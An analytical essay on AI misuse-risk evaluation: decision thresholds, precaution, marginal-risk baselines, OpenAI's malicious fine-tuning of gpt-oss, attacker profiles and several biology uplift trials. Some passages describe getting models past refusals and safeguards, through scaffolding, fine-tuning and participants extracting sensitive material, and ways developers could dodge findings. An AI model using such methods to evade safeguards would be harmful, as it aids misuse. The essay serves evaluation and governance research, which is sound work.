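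Hand's formula is the threshold rule without r, but his ruling took r into account. He found that the attendant could not have kept the barge from breaking loose, because the men who checked its ropes would have ignored him. But if the attendant had been aboard, he could have called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore reduced the barge owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision.

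Hand put no numbers on the three variables. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, and he counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that it was fair to require an attendant during working hours of daylight, and he left open whether one was required at night. A developer who applied the formula to biological weapons would have less evidence to use, because barges break loose fairly often but nobody has seen an AI model help cause an epidemic.

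Rudner (1953) makes a related argument from the philosophy of science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argues that no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. The threshold rule is one way to make "strong enough" exact. A developer that should act at a 0.2% probability of harm has to be 99.8% confident of safety before it does nothing, while 80% confidence is enough for the smaller harm.

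Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that other people should decide what to do. This would be an attractive division of labor for AI evaluations. Evaluators would estimate how likely a model is to give uplift, and the developer or a regulator would compare the estimate with a threshold. Rudner had anticipated the objection and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. This answer isn't very convincing on its own, because a scientist can report a range and say how uncertain it is.

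Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which looks at decisions scientists make before they have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin. Over the next twelve years, pathologists evaluated the same liver slides twice more, and the tumor counts changed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify some of the abnormalities, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count. If pathologists classify every borderline slide as healthy, they will miss some cancers, and regulators who rely on the count may protect the public too little. If they classify every borderline slide as cancerous, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation.

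AI evaluators face similar choices when they decide how long to spend on elicitation, or whether to pass a participant's plan that has a vague step. If they fail every vague plan, they will get fewer false positives and more false negatives. A better test can reduce both kinds of error, but it may be expensive. Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year cancer study with 200 rats. Jeffrey's division of labor can still work for AI if evaluators publish these choices with the result, so that whoever applies the threshold knows whether the estimate is probably too high or too low.

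### Why evaluators may underestimate the danger

Supporters of the possibility standard have reasons to think that an honest estimate of p will often be too low. One is the elicitation problem, which makes a test result only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. After Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and organizes its work, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

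This shows that a low score can be badly wrong, but a developer that insisted on an upper bound would have to treat even very weak models as dangerous. A negative result can still be good evidence if the test is sensitive enough. In the example above, a negative result reduces the probability of uplift from 1% to about 0.13% if the test has 90% sensitivity, but only to 0.63% if it has 50% sensitivity. A developer that wants to rely on a negative result should therefore have to show how hard its evaluators tried.

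Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators don't have to find everything a model can do, only what attackers could get from it. Evaluators can therefore assess the risk if they are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart believe that evaluations in 2024 fell well short of this and were extremely likely to miss important threats or capabilities.

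Attackers also have more time, because testers generally work toward a release date and attackers can continue for as long as they have the model. Suppose one approach in a thousand gets a model to give dangerous help. Testers who try 500 approaches have about a 39% chance of finding one that works, while attackers who try 10,000 between them are almost certain to find one.

But testers' and attackers' attempts differ in quality. Testers can use a version of the model without trained refusals, and they can bring in specialists who recognize a correct answer. A novice with 10,000 answers may not know which one to believe. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state with money and expertise. They add that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly, unless the model exceeds human ability or saves them a lot of money.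 The argument from time is therefore strongest when the attackers are a determined group with some expertise. It is stronger still if the developer releases the weights or somebody steals them, because the attackers can then do nearly everything the evaluators could.

Open weights raise a separate problem because the developer can't take them back. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. A developer could do this by offering a model through its own service first and releasing the weights a year later if nothing alarming happens. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and the delay is much less useful if people can already download a comparable model.

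Past frequency is also a poor guide to what people will do with a new capability. The cost-loss model suits weather because weather doesn't adapt to precautions, whereas attackers look for weak points. If an AI model makes a new kind of attack easier, more people may try it, and the absence of past attacks may mean only that they were too difficult. However, attackers who choose what works will often choose something other than AI, so the new capability may change little if stolen passwords or ordinary explosives remain easier to use. Attackers' ability to adapt is a good reason not to set p at zero just because the harm has never happened, but it doesn't determine how much higher p should be.

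### Tiny probabilities, lost benefits and false alarms

An opponent of the possibility standard can point out that the threshold approaches zero as the harm grows. With the same $10 million response, a $10 trillion harm gives a threshold of two in a million. Developers would probably struggle to show that any capable model falls below that, so every result would become a finding. They would also have to pay the $10 million for every model and every imaginable catastrophe.

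Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that some very unlikely harms deserve attention. He thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, but that a huge investment makes no sense for a one-in-a-billion harm unless it would be truly catastrophic. He notes that people buy insurance partly because they dislike a small risk of a large loss. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is slightly smaller. A society with the same preference would act on catastrophic risks at probabilities somewhat lower than expected loss alone would justify.

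Nobody can distinguish a two-in-a-million chance from a two-in-a-billion chance by testing a language model, so a decision that depends on that difference depends on a guess. A supporter of the possibility standard can reply that a harm should enter the calculation only if someone can describe how it would come about. Even Sunstein, in setting out the strong view he rejects, assumes some minimum scientific plausibility to avoid absurdity. This reply answers much of the objection, but it replaces the possibility standard with something close to the plausible-pathway standard.

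The strong view that Sunstein rejects is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The "cannot rule it out" half of the possibility standard puts a similar burden on AI developers.

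Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as sensible. He objects that the strong version gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks of its own and a consistent believer would have to take precautions against those too. His most familiar example is the "drug lag". A government that requires extensive testing before approving a medicine protects people from dangerous drugs, but others die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Similarly, a developer that blocks questions about viruses may prevent an attack, but may also slow a laboratory developing a vaccine.

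C should include the harm to these victims. If a response to the $10 billion harm costs $10 million in staff and software and also destroys $990 million worth of medical progress, C is $1 billion and the threshold rises from 0.2% to 20%. A developer that considers only its own budget can therefore be too cautious, and not only too careless.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies to critics that the risks of taking a precaution and of not taking it are often far from equal. For example, it says that saving energy carries no appreciable risk and would avoid the need for some offshore oil wells, which can cause serious and irreversible harm. This example is favorable to precaution, and many restrictions on AI would have real drawbacks. But the risks are also unequal for some AI precautions, such as asking people who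 want detailed help with dangerous pathogens to prove that they work in a laboratory. When both choices carry risks, we need to compare them before concluding that they cancel out.

Considering each decision separately leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms. In the earlier example, 198 of the 207 positive results were wrong about uplift, and only about one positive result in 230 would be followed by actual harm. People who saw many warnings and no harm might start to ignore them, even though each warning was justified by the numbers available at the time.

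In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith extend the cost-loss model for weather warnings to include q, the share of warnings that people obey. The expected cost when forecasters issue a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL, where C is the cost of taking precautions, p is the probability of the event, and L is the loss it causes without precautions. A warning that everyone ignores therefore has the same expected cost as no warning. If q stays the same however often forecasters warn people, the best threshold for warning doesn't change. If frequent warnings reduce q, forecasters may do better to save them for more serious cases.

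With the invented figures, responding to a 0.43% probability of a $10 billion harm gains about $12 million on average, and responding to a 5% probability gains $240 million. If a run of the weaker warnings halved the chance that anyone responded to the stronger one, the average loss would be $120 million, as much as responding to ten weaker warnings gains. It is unclear how quickly developers or governments would lose interest. The problem is probably worse for public warnings than for a developer's own rules, because a company can commit in advance to adding filters whenever a test is positive, regardless of how its staff feel about earlier results.

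### Graded responses

These objections lose much of their force if a safety finding need not be a yes-or-no matter with one burdensome response. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. He also praises European Commission guidance that calls for measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection, after examining the costs and benefits of both action and inaction.

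Pauker and Kassirer formalize this for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), deriving two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one. If the probability is between them, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

The same method works for the $10 billion harm. Suppose the test costs $1 million and has the error rates given earlier. If the chance that the model gives uplift is below about 0.7%, the test isn't worth its price. If the chance is between 0.7% and about 12%, the developer should run the test and add filters and monitoring if the result is positive. Above 12%, the developer already has a safety finding and should add them without waiting for the test.

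Real tests usually give a score, which contains more information than a pass or a fail. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that doctors who treat such a test as yes-or-no will test too seldom, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A fixed passing score for AI is therefore unlikely to suit both a small model and one that has already done well on several related tests.

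More drastic responses need more evidence. Suppose that withholding the model costs $500 million and prevents 90% of the expected harm. Compared with filters and monitoring, it costs another $490 million and prevents another 40% of that harm, so withholding makes sense only if the probability of harm exceeds about 12%. At a probability of 0.43%, the developer should add filters and monitoring and release the model.

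The calculation is different for open weights, because users can remove the filters. If withholding the model is the only response that works, the developer should withhold it once the probability of misuse exceeds about 5.6%, less than half the threshold for a model it runs as a service. But if comparable models are already available for download, withholding one more may prevent only 10% of the harm, which raises the threshold to 50%. This higher threshold supports Reflection AI's decision to release Beam, but it applies only if the other models are comparable for the attackers in question. Otherwise the 5.6% threshold applies, which supports the concern that releasing open weights can't be undone.

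Graded responses make it reasonable to take weak evidence seriously, since a possibility of harm may be enough to require another test or a report to a regulator without being enough to stop a release. They also make it easy for a reluctant developer to avoid stronger action by commissioning more tests. A developer can make such avoidance harder by fixing in advance which result leads to which response, and by what date. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a useful check on how a threshold is worded, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it.

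## Uplift compared with what, and for which misuser?

The case for releasing Beam depended on a comparison with models that attackers could already download. Every claim about uplift is relative, so a developer has to choose what to compare its model with. It also has to choose which misusers to consider, because a model that helps a novice a great deal may add little to a government laboratory.

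### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called it the critical question about open-weight models and judged the evidence on it to be quite limited. A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for analyzing it, which they adapted from threat modeling in computer security:

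1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what the model adds, given the existing risk and defenses.
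5. **Consider how easily defenses could adapt.** The same models may help defenders.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged it low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to fix flaws first, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had existed for decades, but people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then run the fine-tuned model on an ordinary laptop or phone.

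The cyber conclusion dates from February 2024 and depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption now looks doubtful. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from a Washington think tank, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. A marginal-risk analysis therefore needs a date, and later readers can use the sixth step to see which assumptions to check.

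The same researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily flawed, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk. A missing comparison doesn't show that the increase is small, either. Someone who holds the marginal-uplift standard will see no finding in such a study, while someone who holds the possibility standard may see a reason for safeguards. The framework helps locate this disagreement but doesn't establish who has the burden of proof.

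*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, also applies only to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Under the guidelines, developers should write a profile of each threat before training a model, then estimate the likelihood and impact of the harm. The estimate should account for the tools attackers already have, including existing models, and for obstacles such as limited access to materials. It should also account for how many malicious actors there may be and how willing they are to cause harm.

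NIST leaves developers to decide how much marginal risk is too much based on their own risk tolerances, which may reflect their legal obligations. In 2024 comments on the first draft, the US nonprofits CDT and Data & Society asked for clearer guidance on how developers should calculate those tolerances. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework similarly lacks a way to weigh the marginal risk of a release against its benefits.

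### One result, four baselines

Suppose half the participants in a trial can write a workable laboratory plan with a new model's help, and the developer counts a result as a finding if the success rate is more than 1.25 times the baseline. The figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | New model's 50% as a multiple | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 25 | Yes |
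| Internet search | 20% | 2.5 | Yes |
| Last year's best model | 36% | About 1.4 | Yes |
| Best freely downloadable model | 48% | About 1.04 | No |

Almost no attacker works without tools, so the first row mostly shows how hard the task is. A comparison with internet search is more informative because it measures what AI adds. A model that accurately describes a dangerous virus may only be repeating what is already in an encyclopedia. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, calls one MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it assessed the dangers of open models without comparing them with closed models or a web search.

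A comparison with last year's model measures the change from one release to the next. It is easy to get wrong because evaluators often test the new model with its refusals removed, while attackers may have had the old one only through a service that blocked many of their requests. If the old safeguards worked, the baseline for most attackers was closer to internet search. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming, without checking, that a closed model's safeguards work.

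The fourth row is the most relevant to whether withholding this model would prevent harm, but a developer should include a downloadable model in the baseline only if the attacker can run it and get the same help from it. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a result that counts as a finding against this baseline in January may no longer count by December.

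### Ten small steps

When uplift is measured against existing models, the baseline rises each time somebody releases a better one. Suppose a developer treats a result as a finding only if the new model gives more than 1.25 times the uplift of its predecessor, and each of ten successive models gives 1.1 times the uplift of the one before. None of the ten results counts as a finding, but the tenth model gives about 2.6 times (1.1^10) the uplift of the original baseline. If attackers need twice the uplift of the original baseline to succeed, the eighth model already gives them enough.

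The steps also get larger. The first model adds 0.1 times the first baseline and the tenth adds about 0.24 times, although both are 10% increases. If the developer released only every third model, however, each release would give 1.33 times the uplift of the last and would count as a finding, so the rule is easier on a company that releases the same improvements in smaller steps. Several companies can produce the same effect unintentionally by taking turns improving on one another's models.

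The moving baseline does fit the developer's decision about the tenth model, since withholding it prevents only the last 10% increase once anyone can download the ninth. But it omits part of the risk of the earlier releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next model and makes that model easier to justify. A full account of the first model's marginal risk would include its effect on later releases, though that effect is hard to estimate and could easily be left out.

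A simpler remedy is to fix the date of the baseline, as in OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. In the earlier example, the third model counts as a finding if the baseline is fixed before the first model, because it reaches 1.33 times the baseline. But every later model then counts as a finding too, so the label no longer distinguishes a small improvement from a large one. The comparison also gets harder to run, since a control group today would need a version of the internet without AI-generated answers.

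A developer can use both baselines, the fixed one to decide whether a result is a safety finding and the moving one to help decide which response would do any good.

### When another developer releases without safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to this arrangement. Its threshold for biology has a fixed baseline, but a separate clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

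The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's filters would block 100 attackers, but 90 of them would then get the same help from the unprotected model. The filters would deny help to only ten, so justifying them takes a higher probability of harm, and they would still block some legitimate questions from biologists.

But those ten attackers still matter if each could kill thousands of people, and the framework doesn't specify whether they would count as a "meaningful" increase. The number who would switch is also a guess. Some people will stay with the product they know, or lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

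The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is weaker than it seems. If the other model has open weights and users can remove its refusals, almost any filter is more protective. And if several companies adopted similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, and each reduction would look small compared with the previous level. This is the same problem as the ten small steps, except that safeguards get weaker instead of models getting stronger. The public acknowledgment is probably the best protection against this decline, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had invoked the clause and could ask for its evidence.

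The clause changes only the required response. The model has still crossed the threshold, and that is still a safety finding. A developer that instead measured uplift against the competitor's model could reach the same outcome less openly, by reporting no finding.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open models

OpenAI had to choose a baseline for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Under its framework, testers should match the access attackers will have, which includes fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

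For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to attackers, but it did not substantially advance it.

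The margins in biology were narrow. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI said that these results together contributed to its decision to release the models. The comparison with o3 tested the models against the High threshold, but it depended on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High, which is open to question given how well o3 did against virology experts. The comparison with other open models measured how much risk release would add, and it supported release because attackers already had something similar. It is hard to tell whether either comparison would have been enough by itself. If gpt-oss had matched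 the other open models but clearly beaten o3, the first result would have supported release and the second would have counted against it.

A moving baseline also allows slight increases like the one gpt-oss may have made over existing open models. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to release it, because withholding it might have prevented very little. The fine-tuning is a strength of the study, because a determined attacker would remove the model's refusals.

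### Novices, scientists, criminal groups and states

The fine-tuning study assumed a capable attacker. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million, more than most individuals can afford. A study of what a lone student could do with the same model would need a different design and might produce a different result.

CSIS explains the difference with a ladder and a gate. The ladder's rungs are the expertise, money, materials and other resources an actor needs to cause a particular harm, and the gate is the point at which that harm becomes feasible for them. Most actors already have some of these resources, and a model supplies others. The same model can therefore make the harm feasible for one person while another still lacks much of what they need.

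Zhang's taxonomy describes what an actor starts with using six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organization, infrastructure, money, and time. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang works through two profiles, a radicalized graduate researcher and a small criminal group. The table adds a novice and a state, described in the same terms.

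| Actor | Starting position | Where a model might help |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | No relevant training, public resources, little money | Nearly every step, if the person can follow and check the advice |
| Trained scientist | Graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, under $1,000, one to six months | Planning and getting past practical problems |
| Criminal group | About five people, good AI skills, $50,000 to $1 million, up to a week | Researching targets and filling gaps in knowledge of specific attacks |
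| State | Specialist staff, its own facilities, over $10 million, more than six months | Speed, scale, and problems its own experts find difficult |

If Beam's score on the virology test is a safety finding, it is mainly a finding about people like the trained scientist, who is the most likely of these misusers to benefit. Someone with a laboratory and a failed experiment can act on a correct answer. The score is weak evidence about novices, since almost none of them got anywhere with Beam in the planning trial. A state with its own virologists may gain little from a model that answers half the questions. The criminal group wants money within a week and has no obvious use for virology.

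Zhang accordingly recommends testing the researcher's profile on planning tasks rather than factual recall, with participants who hold doctorates instead of second-year undergraduates. For the criminal group, evaluators should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. Zhang also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they have a larger computing budget, so a test with a small computing budget can underestimate what a well-funded group would achieve.

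Even with the right participants, which misuser appears to gain most depends on whether evaluators report uplift as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.001% to 0.01%, a scientist's from 2% to 4%, and a state's from 80% to 84% (these figures are invented). As a ratio, the novice gains most, with a tenfold increase, while the state's increase of 1.05 times falls below a limit of 1.25. In percentage points, the state gains most and the novice hardly anything. A developer therefore needs to publish the underlying success rates and not just the multiple. Neither measure shows how many misusers of each kind would try.

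Some capabilities are useful only to experts. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the genomes, and recovered 16 working viruses. The result depended on specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence that AI would help a novice and much stronger evidence that it would help a well-equipped laboratory. Similarly, CSIS says that a model can't supply uranium or centrifuges but might reduce the technical barriers to nuclear weapons for a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

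Developers often leave the assumed misuser vague. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon's weapons threshold refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, which builds coding models, was much more specific about cyberattacks, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. An outsider could check a test against that description much more easily than against a term like "well-resourced".

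Zhang wants developers to specify all six attributes before they see the results, and an outside body to check that the tests matched them. This would make it harder to recruit novices, find no uplift and then claim that the model is safe in general. But the taxonomy allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, so someone has to choose the few worth testing. The tiers also leave room for interpretation. Zhang puts the criminal group in the tier for actors that control their own infrastructure, but describes that infrastructure as rented. The attributes also cover only what actors can do, so even a complete profile doesn't show how many such people exist or what they want.

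### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model can't be safe or unsafe on its own, because harm depends on how people use it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, since the malicious part may be a link that the attacker adds later. They conclude that defenses belong mainly outside the model, where there is more information about what someone is doing, and that evaluators should ask about marginal risk.

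NIST's draft states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", which agrees with much of the evidence on actors and baselines. This is especially clear in cybersecurity, where Kapoor and colleagues point out that looking for a software flaw isn't necessarily misuse, so a company that monitors its users may struggle to tell an attacker from a defender.

The reply is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows who will use it. It can't inspect a link that nobody has written yet, but it can measure the model's capabilities, which will be available to every user who gets past the safeguards. Zhang argues that a developer releasing open weights has to think through the possible attackers in advance. A company that offers its model as a service can instead start with vetted users and expand access later, which lets it use some of the information that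 Narayanan and Kapoor want.

The two positions are compatible if a developer treats a capability result as evidence about a set of plausible users and states what it assumes about the rest of the world. If the safety of a release depends on a barrier outside the model, the developer should also check that the barrier exists. For example, a developer might assume that a novice with good instructions would still have trouble ordering dangerous DNA because suppliers screen their customers. But CSIS reports that an update to the US framework for such screening, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later.

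## What have biological evaluations been taken to show?

A novice with good instructions still has to make them work in a laboratory. Until 2025, hardly anyone had tested how much a language model helps with that, so developers judged the danger mostly from written plans and question sets. Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened, and that people who want to carry one out rarely have the expertise and resources. The observed-misuse standard therefore produces no findings in biology, and any case for safeguards has to rest on tests.

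### Planning an attack on paper

In early 2024, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a trial in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ statistically significantly in viability (p = 0.64).

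A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. It is not the probability that the models made no difference. With so few teams, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. RAND's teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI published its own trial at about the same time, with 50 doctoral-level biologists and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, biologists with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. The differences were not statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

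Neither trial demonstrated uplift, so neither produced a safety finding under the marginal-uplift standard. That doesn't make the results evidence that the models didn't help. The gain of nearly a point out of ten for trained biologists in one trial could matter if it were real, and that trial could not establish whether it was.

Reflection AI took this further step when it concluded from its 20-person trial that Beam offers novices no material uplift, although it described the trial as "not statistically significant". The many zero scores are better evidence for that conclusion than the lack of significance.

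Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to improve on such trials by deciding in advance that "material uplift" would mean an improvement that was statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful. For biology, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. One group planned an attack with internet search, another planned with a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and revised the plan using the model the next day. Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it.

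The Amazon team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the other areas, including biology, experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's, but the plans did not meet the rule for material uplift. Setting the rule beforehand prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the data. But it doesn't change who has the burden of proof, because a trial too small to detect a real effect will still produce no finding.

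### Virology questions

Results on the question sets were much more alarming. Experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Reflection AI also used for Beam. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares this with 28% for novices who had help from language models and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people without much biological training on difficult questions and programming tasks from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several of the leading models of mid-2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores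 for comparison.

Even the lower end of that interval is well above 1, so this counts as demonstrated uplift over internet search. It is also evidence against the argument that a model adds nothing if its answers draw on public information, because the control group had access to the same information. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive material despite the models' safeguards.

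The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so participants must sometimes have ignored or spoiled a good answer. A question set that tests only the model can therefore overestimate what a novice would achieve with it. The study is limited because participants knew which group they were in and some had experience testing language models. It also took place entirely on computers, so it did not test laboratory skills such as keeping a cell culture alive.

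### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests and answers.

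Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols and no teacher. They worked on five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

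| Outcome | Internet only | With models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among participants who met the attendance requirement | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was one person. That group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Its members also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

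The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with enough completions, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

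### No finding and a finding from the same data

Suppose a developer had agreed to act on the pooled result. Whether it has a safety finding depends on the rule it adopted.

| Rule | Relevant end of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the trial demonstrates uplift (the whole interval is above 1) | 0.74, below 1 | No finding |
| Act unless the trial rules out a doubling (the whole interval is below 2) | 2.62, above 2 | Finding |
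| Act unless the trial rules out a tripling (the whole interval is below 3) | 2.62, below 3 | No finding |

The first rule applies the marginal-uplift standard. The other two are versions of "cannot rule it out", and they disagree because someone has to choose how much uplift would matter. The results are the same with the observed completion rates for the core tasks, where the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.)

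A demonstration rule gives developers a reason to run small trials, because a developer that tests ten people will rarely demonstrate anything and so will rarely have to act. Under the second rule, a small trial almost always produces a finding, so a developer that wants to avoid a finding has a reason to pay for a larger trial. This is a strong argument for the second rule when the developer runs the trial itself.

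A clearer answer may require a much larger trial, though. If the models made no difference and 6.6% of novices finished the core tasks, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate. If 20% of novices finished, about 130 in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore also get a clearer answer by giving people more time or setting intermediate goals, since either could raise the share who succeed.

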